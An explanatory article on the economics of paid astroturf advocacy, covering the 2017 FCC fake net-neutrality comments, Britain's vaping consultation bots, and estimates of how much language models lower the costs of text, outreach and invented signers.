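# How Language Models Change the Economics of Paid Astroturf Advocacy

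## What is paid astroturf advocacy, and who sells it?

Astroturf advocacy is a paid, organised campaign that its backers present as spontaneous public opinion, while hiding who is paying or where the messages come from. The usual product is a pile of letters to a legislator or regulator, each apparently written by a private citizen, unprompted. The name comes from a brand of artificial grass, and *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), by Edward Walker, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, traces its political use to 1985, when Lloyd Bentsen, then a senator from Texas, applied it to mail that the insurance industry had generated. Sponsors, the companies and groups that pay for such campaigns, mostly buy them from specialist consultancies. For most of the trade's history, either somebody had to write each letter or everyone sent the same one. Language models, AI systems that produce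 text on request, can now write any number of different letters at almost no cost, so astroturfing has become a problem for the companies that build and sell those models.

### One goal, four methods

Suppose a manufacturer of gas water heaters wants the US Department of Energy to withdraw a proposed efficiency standard. It can send a lobbyist to the officials in charge, who know whom the lobbyist represents. This kind of paid, direct contact is called inside lobbying.

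The manufacturer can also email its customers and the plumbers who install its heaters, explain under its own name how the standard would affect prices, and ask them to tell the department what they think. This is grassroots lobbying, which means getting members of the public to press officials on an issue, and here the manufacturer does it openly and honestly. If few people reply, it might write the text for them, so that a customer only has to add a name and click. The department then receives several thousand copies of one form letter. Officials may give these letters little weight, but they can tell from the identical wording that somebody organised the mailing.

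Or the manufacturer pays a consultancy to set up "Homeowners for Affordable Hot Water", keeps its own name off the website, and lets the new group do the asking. Now the department seems to be hearing from a movement. This is astroturf, and it would still be astroturf if every homeowner meant every word. In the worst version the consultancy skips the homeowners altogether and puts real people's names under letters they have never seen. (The person in whose name a letter goes out is its signer, whether or not that person knows about it.)

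All four methods take money and planning, so neither of these makes a campaign astroturf. Critics often use the word more loosely. Walker finds that they apply it when organisers gave people incentives to take part, when participants did not believe or never made the statements in their names, or when a wealthy sponsor stayed hidden. Fraud and hidden sponsorship are the grounds that matter. Incentives are a weak ground, because nearly every advocacy group offers its members something, if only information, company or the feeling of having a say. Some incentives are crude, though, as when a consumer rewards programme offered members fifty points, good for discounts with retailers, for emailing Congress about seniors' medical benefits.

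Consultants tend to accept only the first of those two. One founder, whom Walker calls Phil Frederick, argued that if a farmer has a credible interest in an issue and can explain it, it makes little difference whether he heard of it from a consultant or from a box of Rice Krispies. Others pointed out that federal law does not require advocacy groups to name their donors either. Frederick's argument seems right about the sincerity of the letter. But an official who reads five hundred letters from a homeowners' group also infers how many homeowners cared enough to organise, and that inference is wrong if a manufacturer organised them.

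### Why regulators receive so many letters

Much of this mail goes to agencies rather than legislators, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires US agencies to publish proposed rules and rule changes and invite written public comments. Anyone may comment, including companies and foreigners, and commenters do not normally have to prove who they are. The agency must consider the comments and explain its final rule. Courts expect it to answer significant comments, meaning those that would give it reason to change the rule if they were correct, and can throw out a rule if the agency ignored one.

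An agency may lawfully adopt a rule that most commenters opposed, because the comment process is not a vote. One engineer's letter showing an error in the test data can count for more than fifty thousand requests to drop the proposal. Sponsors still want large numbers of comments, mostly for reasons outside the legal test. The people who run agencies are largely political appointees who answer to a president and to congressional committees, and they see a high count as a sign of a coming fight. Friendly legislators and journalists can quote the number, and sorting the comments takes up staff time. An organised effort to send an agency many similar comments is called a mass comment campaign. These campaigns are not improper in themselves, and unions and environmental groups run them openly.

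In 2010, for-profit colleges used this approach to fight a Department of Education proposal to cut off federal student aid to programmes whose graduates could not comfortably repay their loans. A group called Students for Academic Choice collected some 32,000 signatures against the proposal. According to Walker, the colleges' own trade association came up with the idea for the group and provided its website and first resources. One of the group's leaders, a student of veterinary technology in Wisconsin, believed in the cause and was frank with a reporter about who had started it. The final rule threatened about 5 percent of for-profit institutions, compared with 16 percent under earlier drafts. The industry was also spending millions on lobbying, so nobody can say how much the signatures contributed, and whether mass letters change decisions at all is disputed.

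### The firms and their clients

Firms in this industry are hard to count because they prefer to stay out of sight. Walker started with the directory of the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, where they advertise, and found 712 firms in the listings for 1990 to 2004. Phone calls and website checks narrowed these to 138 that were still in business and still mobilising the public for clients. About 31 of them (22.5 percent) answered a survey in 2010, so every percentage from the survey has a wide margin of error. The firms that answered resembled the rest in size and type of client but leaned more Democratic. Walker also interviewed twenty consultancies and collected the client lists that firms publish on their websites, but none of these methods is likely to find a firm that forges letters.

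Clem Whitaker and Leone Baxter founded Campaigns, Inc., the first American political consulting firm, in California in 1933. They later worked for the American Medical Association against President Truman's plan for national health insurance. By one count they lined up 1,829 groups, and the letters of protest in the Truman archives have suspiciously similar wording. Firms that specialised in mobilising the public appeared only in the 1970s and 1980s, after citizens' groups had shown that computerised mailing lists and cheap long-distance calls could turn scattered supporters into pressure on Congress. Businesses facing new regulators copied them. One of the earliest consultants told Walker that tobacco and nuclear power drove the first demand. Election consultants, who needed an income between elections, supplied much of the skill and made up 26 percent of the firms' founders, the largest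 single group.

To test this account, Walker counted new consultancies in eleven regions of the country between 1972 and 2002. Each additional trade association founded in a region was associated with 4.9 percent more new consultancies the following year, and each additional citizens' group with 2.4 percent more. Changes in political participation and trust in government had no detectable association. These are correlations, but they suggest that the consultancies grew where people were already organising, rather than to fill a gap left by an apathetic public.

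The amount of money involved is less certain, and the two estimates here are informed guesses. *Campaigns & Elections* estimated an $800 million industry in 1993 and 1994, and the newspaper article *Grass Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* (Walker, 2012) put it at $1 billion a year.

Companies and their trade associations make up 38 percent of the average consultancy's clients. Election candidates account for 26 percent and advocacy groups for 18 percent, while parties, government bodies and unions have smaller shares. Corporations need the service more than membership groups do because they have no members to call on. For *Models of corporate grassroots* (2014), an appendix to the book, Walker searched the consultants' client lists for every publicly traded company in the Fortune 500 and found 174 of 444, or 39 percent. Wal-Mart, IBM, AT&T and Pfizer were among the most frequently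 listed. The figure may be too high, because some listed companies may have bought only polling or publicity, or too low, because consultancies have good reason to leave their most sensitive clients off their websites. Protest and controversy made companies more likely to hire consultants, but only if they had weaker reputations. Well-regarded companies hired consultants too, especially in heavily regulated industries.

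### From the client's brief to the delivered letters

A campaign starts with what the client wants and which official or body can grant it. In the survey, the main targets were legislation, agency decisions, elections and ballot measures. Of the campaigns aimed at agencies, half targeted state agencies, 29 percent local ones and 21 percent federal ones.

The consultancy then decides whose support would be most influential. For corporate clients, the surveyed firms rank local opinion leaders, such as the heads of civic groups, above customers and employees. Consultants next build a list of people to approach, using voter files, which record how often a person votes, and sometimes magazine subscriptions and purchase records. They look for people likely to say yes, which in practice means people already active in politics.

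The firm then contacts potential recruits. In a method common in the early 1990s, a computer dialled the number, an operator explained the client's position, and anyone who agreed was connected for free to the White House or their member of Congress. For letters, staff supply talking points or a draft, which the recruit accepts or rewrites, and the letter goes to the official under the recruit's name. Some firms also coach recruits for in-person meetings, which are the hardest method to get people to agree to but, according to consultants, the most persuasive.

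The median firm's leading campaign reached about 4,000 people and got nearly 1,000 of them to act, though a few very large campaigns raised the average number of people reached above 750,000. The median firm earned about $175,000 from its biggest campaign. Senior consultants charged $150 to $400 an hour, and monthly retainers ran from $5,000 to $30,000. One firm told Walker that it avoids promising a set number of letters because a bill can change in committee and make the letters already gathered useless.

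Such prices cover fixed costs, such as planning the campaign, choosing the message and setting up the website, and the marginal cost of producing each additional letter. Say the fixed costs are $50,000 and each letter costs $10 in calls and staff time. A thousand letters then cost $60,000, or $60 apiece, and ten thousand cost $150,000, or $15 apiece. Cheaper letters reduce the price of large campaigns far more than that of small ones. If the marginal cost drops to $1, the small campaign saves 15 percent and the large one saves 60 percent. The $10 covers recruiting as well as writing, because in the median campaign a firm had to approach about four people for each one who acted.

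### Recruiting supporters and inventing them

Walker says most of this work recruits people who already agree with the client, or who come to agree once someone has explained the issue. He compares it to laying sod, which is real grass grown somewhere else. Much of the evidence should be treated with caution because it comes from consultants describing their own trade, but they do have a practical motive to avoid forgery. In 2009 an employee of a well-known firm, working for a client in the energy industry, sent a Virginia congressman forged constituent letters opposing a climate bill. The discovery led to a congressional hearing and unwelcome attention for the whole advocacy industry.

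Hiding the sponsor is more common, and the participants may be sincere. Wal-Mart has both disclosed and obscured its sponsorship. Its Community Action Network, which rallied shoppers and local leaders behind new stores, carried the company's name. An earlier campaign, Working Families for Wal-Mart, described the company as one of several funders when it was the only one.

Other campaigns use people whose agreement is doubtful. After Time Warner Cable dropped a television channel, a consultancy working for the channel advertised for protesters at $20 an hour and told them not to speak to the press. Employees who write to Congress at their employer's request may agree with the message or may fear what happens if they refuse. In the most extreme cases, the supposed signers never took part, as with millions of the comments the Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 on net neutrality,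 the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

### The same service as software

A sponsor can now buy much of this without hiring a consultant. Platforms such as Quorum and VoterVoice sell software for recruiting people to contact officials. A visitor to the campaign's page types in a name and address, and the software finds the right officials, offers a letter to edit or accept, and delivers it. The client usually pays a fixed subscription, so each additional letter costs little beyond the email or advertisement that brought the visitor to the page. A union that signs its appeals and a front group that conceals its sponsor can use the same product.

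Walker's survey covers little of this part of the market because it excluded firms that sold only technical services, and none of the consultancies that responded offered their own participation software. One of the interviews describes how early versions of this software looked to congressional offices. A constituent would read a short text and click a button, which sent an email in their name. When staff followed up about six weeks later, the constituent would deny having sent anything. Offices came to suspect fraud, although many of these people had simply forgotten clicking.

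## What did faking public support cost before language models?

The best evidence of what fake letters cost comes from a 2017 fight over internet regulation, because state investigators later obtained the invoices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, had adopted net neutrality rules in 2015. When its new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed repealing them two years later, the agency received a record 22 million public comments.

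Letitia James, the New York Attorney General, published her office's findings as *Fake Comments* in May 2021. Her staff reviewed tens of thousands of internal emails, planning documents, bank records and invoices, according to the Benton Institute's *New York Office of the Attorney General*, and concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021) breaks down the total. The broadband industry paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments against the rules. A 19-year-old student in California filed more than 7.7 million in favour, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million on the same side. Real people may have sent the remaining 4 million or so.

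### Who paid, and who did the work

The sponsor was Broadband for America, a non-profit group whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the industry's main trade associations. Three of the largest broadband companies supplied most of the money, though James did not name them. Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments* quotes a March 2017 email in which the group's planners hoped to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One broadband executive, a former FCC chairman, wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

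Senior executives from the companies and trade groups oversaw the campaign, and a Washington lobbying firm ran it day to day. To hide the industry's role, they recruited anti-regulation advocacy groups outside the industry as the campaign's public face, according to HotHardware's *Broadband Providers Funded Secret Campaign To Derail Net Neutrality Rules*.

The lobbying firm and the advocacy groups left the collection of names to lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details, often in return for prizes or offers, and sell them. The plan was to get about 80 percent of the comments through co-registration and the rest through online advertisements. In co-registration, someone who enters a name and address to claim a gift card sees a second request next to the first, in this case to join the campaign against net neutrality. Law & Crime reported that the rewards ranged from discounted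 children's films to free trials of male enhancement products. A person who agreed to oppose net neutrality while claiming a discount might not have had strong views about it, but the agreement would have been real.

The orders passed through several layers of companies. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* traces one branch from Broadband for America through a political consultancy and a second company to a small digital advertising firm in California. In another branch, Opt-Intelligence passed its order to Fluent, a marketing company in New York, and to a second intermediary, which passed its share to more companies. Gizmodo counts nine firms in all.

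### Inventing the consent

Fluent was responsible for about 4.8 million of the comments. Investigators found that it had not asked anyone for consent. Like most of the other lead generators, it took names and addresses it already had and presented them as those of people who had joined the campaign.

The Californian advertising firm LCX had no such store of names. It reported that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records stolen in a data breach and posted online in 2016. About 100,000 more came from a list that LCX had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. Lead ID invented responses for 1.5 million people, and the intermediary Ifficient passed on more than 840,000 that its subcontractors had made up, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported when the three firms settled with James.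 The firms' totals add up to more than 8.5 million, probably because some comments appear in both an intermediary's count and a subcontractor's.

The lead generator had a financial incentive to invent consents. Asking people costs money and most of them say no, so a firm that asked honestly would have had fewer names to sell. Copying a row costs nothing. In the file of names, addresses and supposed agreements that the lead generator delivered, an invented row looked the same as a true one, so the only way to tell them apart was to contact some of the people listed. Since nearly all the consents were false, a few dozen phone calls would have been enough.

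The organisers seem not to have made those calls, or not to have acted on them. James found that they ignored warning signs, including complaints from people who had discovered comments in their names. But her office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew directly of the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. The long chain helped the buyers, because each could point to the next firm's assurance that the names were good.

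### Forty-nine cents a comment

James's staff found budget documents that put the cost of generating and submitting the 8.5 million comments at $4.2 million, or about 49 cents each. The campaign also sent Congress more than half a million fake letters. If the $4.2 million covered those too, each message cost about 47 cents.

The $8.2 million that some summaries give instead covers the whole campaign, not just the comments. Inside Towers' *NY AG Fines Companies That Spammed FCC With Fake Comments* reports that the companies spent more than $8 million on the campaign as a whole, and the organisers' plans also included press outreach, social media and coordinated filings by the industry and sympathetic economists. Dividing $8.2 million by the number of comments would give nearly a dollar each, which overstates the cost per comment because it includes these other activities.

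Recruiting real people cost far more. In Walker's survey, the median fee was about $175,000 and the median number of people who acted was nearly 1,000, or roughly $175 a person. That estimate is crude because the two medians may describe different campaigns, and the fee also paid for strategy and for harder tasks than a click. But even if it is ten times too high, real participants cost dozens of times as much as the FCC fakes.

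Very little of the 49 cents can have gone to writing. The comments reused the same wording, so the cost of composing them, spread over millions of copies, was close to zero. Software could file them in bulk. The sponsor paid for real people's names and a claim that those people had consented. Every firm in the chain took its cut before the money reached the one that made up the claim.

The fakes also made a lopsided debate look contested. In May 2017 the data scientist Jeffrey Fossett analysed the comments received so far. Pressman (2017), in *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules*, reported that a single comment against the rules, filed 440,000 times, made up almost 40 percent of the total. Fossett estimated that 97 percent of the nearly 700,000 others supported the rules. Some of those were probably fake too, but there is little sign of the "widespread grassroots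 support" for repeal that the industry's planners wanted to show.

The effect of that display is harder to judge. Pai had proposed the repeal before the comments came in, and the commission voted for it in December 2017. MediaPost's *Broadband Industry Financed Phony Comments Against Net Neutrality* quotes a letter from that month in which the FCC's general counsel told James's predecessor that the agency does not decide by "merely tallying the comments on either side". If that is true, the industry's $4.2 million gave it a talking point but did not change the vote.

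### One student, 7.7 million comments

The student in California had no sponsor that anyone has identified and no subcontractors. The student used software to submit comments automatically, under names and addresses that probably came from FakeNameGenerator.com, a website that makes up personal details. None of the comments used a real person's name. (Gizmodo credits the student with all 9.3 million fakes on that side, but this total includes the 1.6 million that investigators could not trace.)

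One student came close to matching the output of an industry campaign that cost millions. Even if the student's time was worth $5,000, which seems generous, each comment cost less than a tenth of a cent, compared with 49 cents for the industry. New Statesman (2021) reasonably blamed the FCC's lax verification, since the process did nothing to stop comments from invented people.

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the text and the filing were already almost free for anyone willing to repeat wording and invent people. The industry paid hundreds of times more. It says it did not know about the fraud, and James could not show that it did. If it didn't know, it thought it was paying for genuine supporters. But the higher price had advantages even for a buyer who didn't look too closely. A real name and address will pass a check against a postal or voter database, while an invented one usually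 won't. The purchase also came with records of consent, which the student did not have and which let the sponsor claim good faith afterwards.

### The same firms in other dockets

Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, a smaller firm that supplied 329,000 of the FCC comments, had worked on more than 100 advocacy campaigns besides net neutrality. Their job in each was to get people's consent to comments, letters and petitions. According to Insurance Journal, James's office found fraud in nearly all the other campaigns it examined that involved the net neutrality lead generators. It counted more than 1 million fake comments in other rulemaking proceedings and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to federal and state officials.

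In four campaigns in 2017 and 2018, LCX invented the responses behind roughly 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the part of the Interior Department that oversaw offshore drilling leases. Lead ID made up more than half a million responses for campaigns aimed at various federal and state officials between 2017 and 2019.

These cases should worry an agency more than the FCC's does. The net neutrality docket was famous, and volunteers and journalists were examining it within weeks. The other fakes came to light because investigators were already looking into the lead generators for something else. Nobody knows how many similar campaigns used firms that prosecutors never noticed, so the million comments are a minimum.

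If firms at this end of the market routinely invented consent, prices like the 49 cents did not reflect the cost of asking people. An honest firm would have charged sponsors much more for what looked like the same product.

### Britain's vaping consultation

A later case from Britain involved no names. In October 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care opened a consultation on creating a "smokefree generation" and tackling youth vaping, including proposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The department received 118,756 responses and classified 90,835 of them, or 76 percent, as the work of bots. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath documented this in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, using the government's published reports and a freedom of information request.

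According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), every flagged response consisted only of multiple-choice answers. All but two answered just three questions, and more than 99.9 percent of those disagreed with restricting disposable vapes. The same number reported hearing of the consultation through social media.

The flagged responses would have reversed the result. Four out of five of the 27,921 remaining respondents supported the restrictions, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). With the flagged responses included, support would have been 19 percent at most. The department excluded them from its analysis, and the ban went ahead. It also had a poll, cited in the UK Government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*, in which 75 percent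 of adults in Great Britain supported a ban on sweet names, cartoons and bright colours on vape packaging. The poll question was different, but bots could not volunteer to answer it because the pollster chose whom to ask.

The Guardian called these "AI bots", and Bowthorpe (2026) wrote in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* that artificial intelligence had created them. ChatGPT had been available for almost a year by then, so the timing is possible, but there was nothing for a language model to write. A short script that repeatedly fills in three answers on a web form would produce exactly this pattern, and programmers have been able to write one for as long as web forms have existed. Someone may have asked a chatbot to write the script, which would have saved an hour or so.

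Maani and Gilmore could not independently verify the department's classification of the responses as bots, or say who had sent them. Thousands of real people might have left much the same trace if a group of vapers had shared a link on social media with instructions to answer three questions and skip the rest. It seems less likely that more than 90,000 people would follow such instructions with only two exceptions, and the department presumably saw technical data that outsiders did not. Still, an agency that discards responses for being too alike risks discarding those of an organised group of real citizens. Since nobody has identified a sender or a payment, the episode counts as automated interference rather than proven astroturf.

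### What gave them away

Repeated wording was the first clue in the FCC case, and anyone could look for it because the agency publishes the comments. Fossett found 440,000 copies by counting repeated text. Fakes with varied wording could also be detected. In November 2017 another data scientist, Jeff Kao, used software that compared the meaning of comments, not just their exact wording, and found over a million probable fakes, according to Fortune (2017).

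Other fake comments were identifiable from their contact details. Fortune (2017) also reported that in July a group opposed to the rules said it had found 1.3 million suspect comments supporting them, with addresses in France, Russia and Germany and nearly all from a few email domains. The group had an obvious interest in the result. But James's office later found that many of the 1.6 million comments it could not trace had mailing addresses outside the United States, so the group and the office may well have been looking at the same batch.

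Whoever runs a comment website has better evidence of faking than outside analysts, who seldom see its logs. The logs record when each submission arrived and the internet address it came from. Thousands of comments arriving at an even rate through the night, or a large batch from one machine, suggest a script. A careful sender can avoid these patterns by slowing down and spreading the submissions over many connections, but that takes more effort than rewording a letter. The public case against the fake FCC comments rested mostly on their wording, the contact details and the people whose names were on them.

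The people whose names were used without permission did the most damage to the campaign. In May 2017 the advocacy group Fight for the Future set up a website where people could search the docket for their names. Dozens came forward, and some told reporters that the whole subject of net neutrality was new to them. A group of 27 sent Pai an open letter. Pixel Envy's *An Investigation of Fake FCC Comments Ostensibly Against Net Neutrality*, quoting Gizmodo's reporting, says that all of them had supposedly filed the same comment, and that a year later it was still on the FCC's website under their names and addresses. One comment bore the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years before it was filed. Inside Towers reports that a comment in a dead New Yorker's name brought the Attorney General's office into the case.

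A single denial proves little, since people forget what they have clicked on, as congressional offices had learned from early advocacy software. Dozens of denials of the same comment are stronger evidence of fakery, and forgetting cannot explain a comment submitted in a dead man's name. Fakers had to choose between using real people's names, which risked such exposure, and inventing names, as the student did, which would fail any check against a list of real residents.

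In the month of James's report, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the political scientist Henry Farrell argued in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that the scheme came to light because it was "relatively crude", and that AI was making it possible to produce genuine-seeming comments in bulk. They were right about the wording, because a model that writes each letter afresh removes the clue that Fossett found by counting and makes Kao's kind of analysis harder. But it doesn't remove the evidence left by stolen names, server logs and invoices.

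## Which costs do language models lower, and which do they leave?

Language models have cut the price of text almost to zero, but text was a tiny part of the 49 cents that the broadband industry paid for each net neutrality comment in 2017. The rest of an astroturf budget goes on planning, finding or faking signers, outreach (contacting people and asking them to act), delivering the messages and checking the work. The sponsor also runs a risk of exposure, which is not part of the budget. Models now do some of the work in planning and outreach, and they have made checking cheaper for anyone who wants to do it, but they have done little to lower the cost of getting a real person to sign.

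### A formula for the cost of a message

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) gives the most careful estimate of the saving on text. It models how much propagandists would save if a language model wrote their social media posts. Musser had covert state propaganda in mind, but the same calculation applies to any campaign that needs many separate messages.

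When a person writes every message, each one costs w/L, where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of messages written per hour. Musser took both figures from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda offices, where pay ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. These figures put the cost of a post between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44 over the whole range.

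Now suppose that a model writes drafts, and the person reads each one, makes light corrections and approves or rejects it. Reading is faster than writing by some factor a, so reading a draft costs w/(aL). Running the model adds a computing cost, IC. If only a share p of the drafts is usable, the campaign needs 1/p drafts on average for every message it sends. A finished message therefore costs:

(w/(aL) + IC) / p

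This example uses the average of $0.44 and assumes that the person reads five times as fast as they write (a = 5), four drafts in five are usable (p = 0.8) and computing costs a cent a draft (IC = $0.01). Reading one draft costs 8.8 cents, and computing brings that to 9.8 cents. Dividing by 0.8 gives about 12 cents per usable draft, which saves the campaign a little over 70 percent.

If a person reviews drafts a times as fast as they write them, and a fraction p of the model's drafts are usable, the model saves money roughly whenever a is larger than 1/p, because computing is so cheap next to labour. Someone who reviews four times as fast as they write breaks even when one draft in four is usable. Musser was unsure how large a is and tried values from 2 to 10. On average, the model began to save money once about 25 percent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 percent range of 12 to 51 percent.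 At 75 percent usable, the saving was about two-thirds, or $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. A highly reliable model saved about 70 percent.

Musser acknowledges that the estimate is rough. It assumes Russian wages and short posts of about 40 tokens (the words and pieces of words by which developers price their models). The values for a come from studies of programmers who accept or reject suggested code, because nobody had timed propagandists. The formula also covers only the cost of text, and Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

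Writing also seems to have taken up little of the staff's time in Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the campaign, had a team of 400 publishing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height, or two or three per person. The count probably misses much of what they wrote, but even if the true number was ten times higher, each employee could have done a week's writing in a few hours at the speeds Musser used, leaving most of the week for other work.

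### Twenty thousand letters at late-2026 prices

Advocacy letters are longer than social media posts, and American writers earn more than Russian ones. A writer paid $25 an hour who wrote four 250-word letters an hour would cost $6.25 a letter. At that rate, 20,000 letters, roughly the size of a 2025 campaign aimed at Southern California's air-quality regulator, would cost $125,000.

Hardly any sponsors paid for separately written letters, because everyone could sign the same one. So a sponsor who switches to a model saves much less money than Musser's percentages suggest. The gain is in quality, because 20,000 different letters now cost about as much as 20,000 copies of one letter.

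A 250-word letter is about 330 tokens, so 20,000 letters come to 6.6 million tokens. In autumn 2026, OpenAI charged $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its main range, $10 for GPT-6 Sol and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic charged $10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 for the more capable model of that name.

The sponsor still has to find 20,000 people to sign. RumbleUp, an American company that sells political texting, lists a price of 2 cents per segment for orders of 250,000 to 2.5 million messages on its home page, *The #1 Peer-to-Peer Texting Platform for Campaigns and Organizations*. (Networks split longer texts into segments, and the company says many campaigns assume two per message.) For advertising, non-profits paid an average of $2.81 for each lead, meaning one new supporter's contact details, according to ECDA's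 *Takeaways from M+R's Benchmarks Study 2026*. ECDA trains progressive campaigners in Europe, and its summary reports on a survey of more than 180 mostly American non-profits.

| What the sponsor buys | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 letters by hand | $6.25 a letter | $125,000 |
| The same from GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 per million tokens | $3.30 |
| From GPT-6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 per million | $66 |
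| From Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 per million | $264 |
| From GPT-6 Astra | $50 per million | $330 |
| Texts to 500,000 people | Two segments at 2 cents | $20,000 |
| Texts plus hired staff to send and reply | A further 2 cents a message | $30,000 |
| 20,000 leads from advertising | $2.81 each | $56,200 |

Letters from the most expensive model cost less than 2 percent as much as the cheapest way of reaching half a million people, and letters from Luna cost about one six-thousandth as much. The full cost of the text would be somewhat higher, because the instructions for each letter also use tokens. At 500 tokens per letter, they would add between $1 and $100 to the total. Models that reason before they answer also use more tokens, according to OpenAI's rate card for business customers. If the reasoning took ten times as many tokens as the letter, Luna's output would cost only about $36, and Astra's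 about $3,600.

At the 2023 price Musser used for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, the same letters would have cost about $400. Text was therefore a trivial expense as soon as models could write a decent letter, so the steep fall in prices since then matters little to a sponsor.

### Finding people who will sign

Half a million texts would produce 20,000 signers only if 4 percent of recipients signed, which is optimistic. TrueSense, a fundraising agency, reports from the same 2026 benchmarks that 1.4 percent of recipients respond to an advocacy email, and those recipients had already joined the organisation's mailing list. At that rate, 20,000 signers would take more than 1.4 million texts, at a cost of about $57,000. This is close to the $56,200 for leads, so about $3 per willing person seems a fair estimate for a simple request. Harder requests cost far more, as the fees in Walker's survey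 show.

Buying attention alone is cheaper but less useful, because most people who see an advertisement scroll past it. At ECDA's average prices, half a million views cost about $8,200 for a social media advertisement and about $1,800 for a website banner.

Language models save labour once somebody replies to a message. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes companies whose AI agents answer voters' texts on behalf of election candidates. In almost all cases a person writes and sends the first message, and the agent takes over if the recipient replies. The head of one such company, Convos, said it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached about half that target by July.

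In the same report, a partner at another of these companies, Vector Political, said that 5 to 10 percent of people reply. The partner also said that 2.5 million texts had led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The two rates may differ because some people got several texts and some replies were requests to stop. By either figure, the agent talks with only a small minority of the people the sponsor pays to text.

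The most these agents could save is RumbleUp's surcharge for human staff who send messages and answer replies. If an agent did all of that work for free, the half-million texts would cost $20,000 instead of $30,000. Software can't eliminate all of the remaining cost, because mobile networks charge their own fees. Action Network, an online organising platform, puts these at up to 0.75 cents a message, or up to $3,750 for half a million, whichever texting tool the campaign uses.

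Language models save proportionally more on phone calls. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for a live voice model, plus the cost of any other model working behind it. A caller on $18 an hour costs 30 cents a minute, before counting time spent on unanswered calls. The median campaign in Walker's survey reached about 4,000 people. If each of them took a five-minute call, the wages would come to $6,000 and the voice model to about $1,000. The saving of about $5,000 is roughly 3% of the median fee for such a campaign, $175,000, so calls account for little of the price.

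Outreach could also become cheaper if a model persuaded more of the people it talked to. Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested how persuasive chatbots are in two survey experiments with 10,417 participants (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025). In the first, a chatbot built on a Claude model argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the same lower college fees as state residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still up by about 5 points five weeks later. A video of a teacher making the same case worked equally well. In the second experiment, on three different issues, a newer model did no better than real campaign advertisements.

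The researchers then switched from the survey panel to advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Each cost $3.68, of which about 5 cents paid for the model. Offering a $1 reward cut the cost to $2.64 per conversation, but only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement sent the chatbot more than one message.

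From these figures Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement. The comparison heavily favours the chatbot because it assumes that the chatbot keeps all of its measured effect outside a survey and that an advertisement keeps only 1 percent, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. With the experts' median guess of 14 percent, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The models in the study are old by late 2026, and a stronger one may well persuade better. But almost all of the $3.68 was spent on advertising to bring a person to the conversation, and that expense would be the same with a better model.

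### Inventing signers

A sponsor who does not want to pay for willing people can buy names instead. In a letter or public comment, an identity is usually just a name and a postal address. A language model can invent these, but the people who faked net neutrality comments already got them for almost nothing.

Social media accounts, by contrast, have a market price. To verify that a person is opening an account, platforms usually text a code to a phone number, and vendors sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what vendors charge on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. It was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan,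 where SIM cards cost more and rules require photo identification.

Prices also vary by platform. They averaged about 8 cents globally for Meta, 10 cents for X and 11 cents for TikTok, but 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. In the month before national elections, prices rose 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp, and the Cambridge researchers suspect that demand from political campaigns caused the increases. A working account costs more than the list price because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent.

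Cheap text makes account prices matter more. In Musser's model, fifty posts from one fake account cost $22 to write, so a 26-cent account added only about 1%. At GPT-6 Luna's price, the same fifty posts cost a tenth of a cent, and the account costs 260 times as much as the text. A rule that raised the price of an American account to the Japanese level would have added about a fifth to the cost of an operation run by human writers, but it would multiply the combined cost of accounts and text by nearly twenty for one run by a model. Rules on phone numbers, which were a weak defence when writing was expensive, are therefore much stronger now.

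The index has nothing to say about letters to regulators, where the cheapest identity is still free.

### Planning, delivery and smaller campaigns

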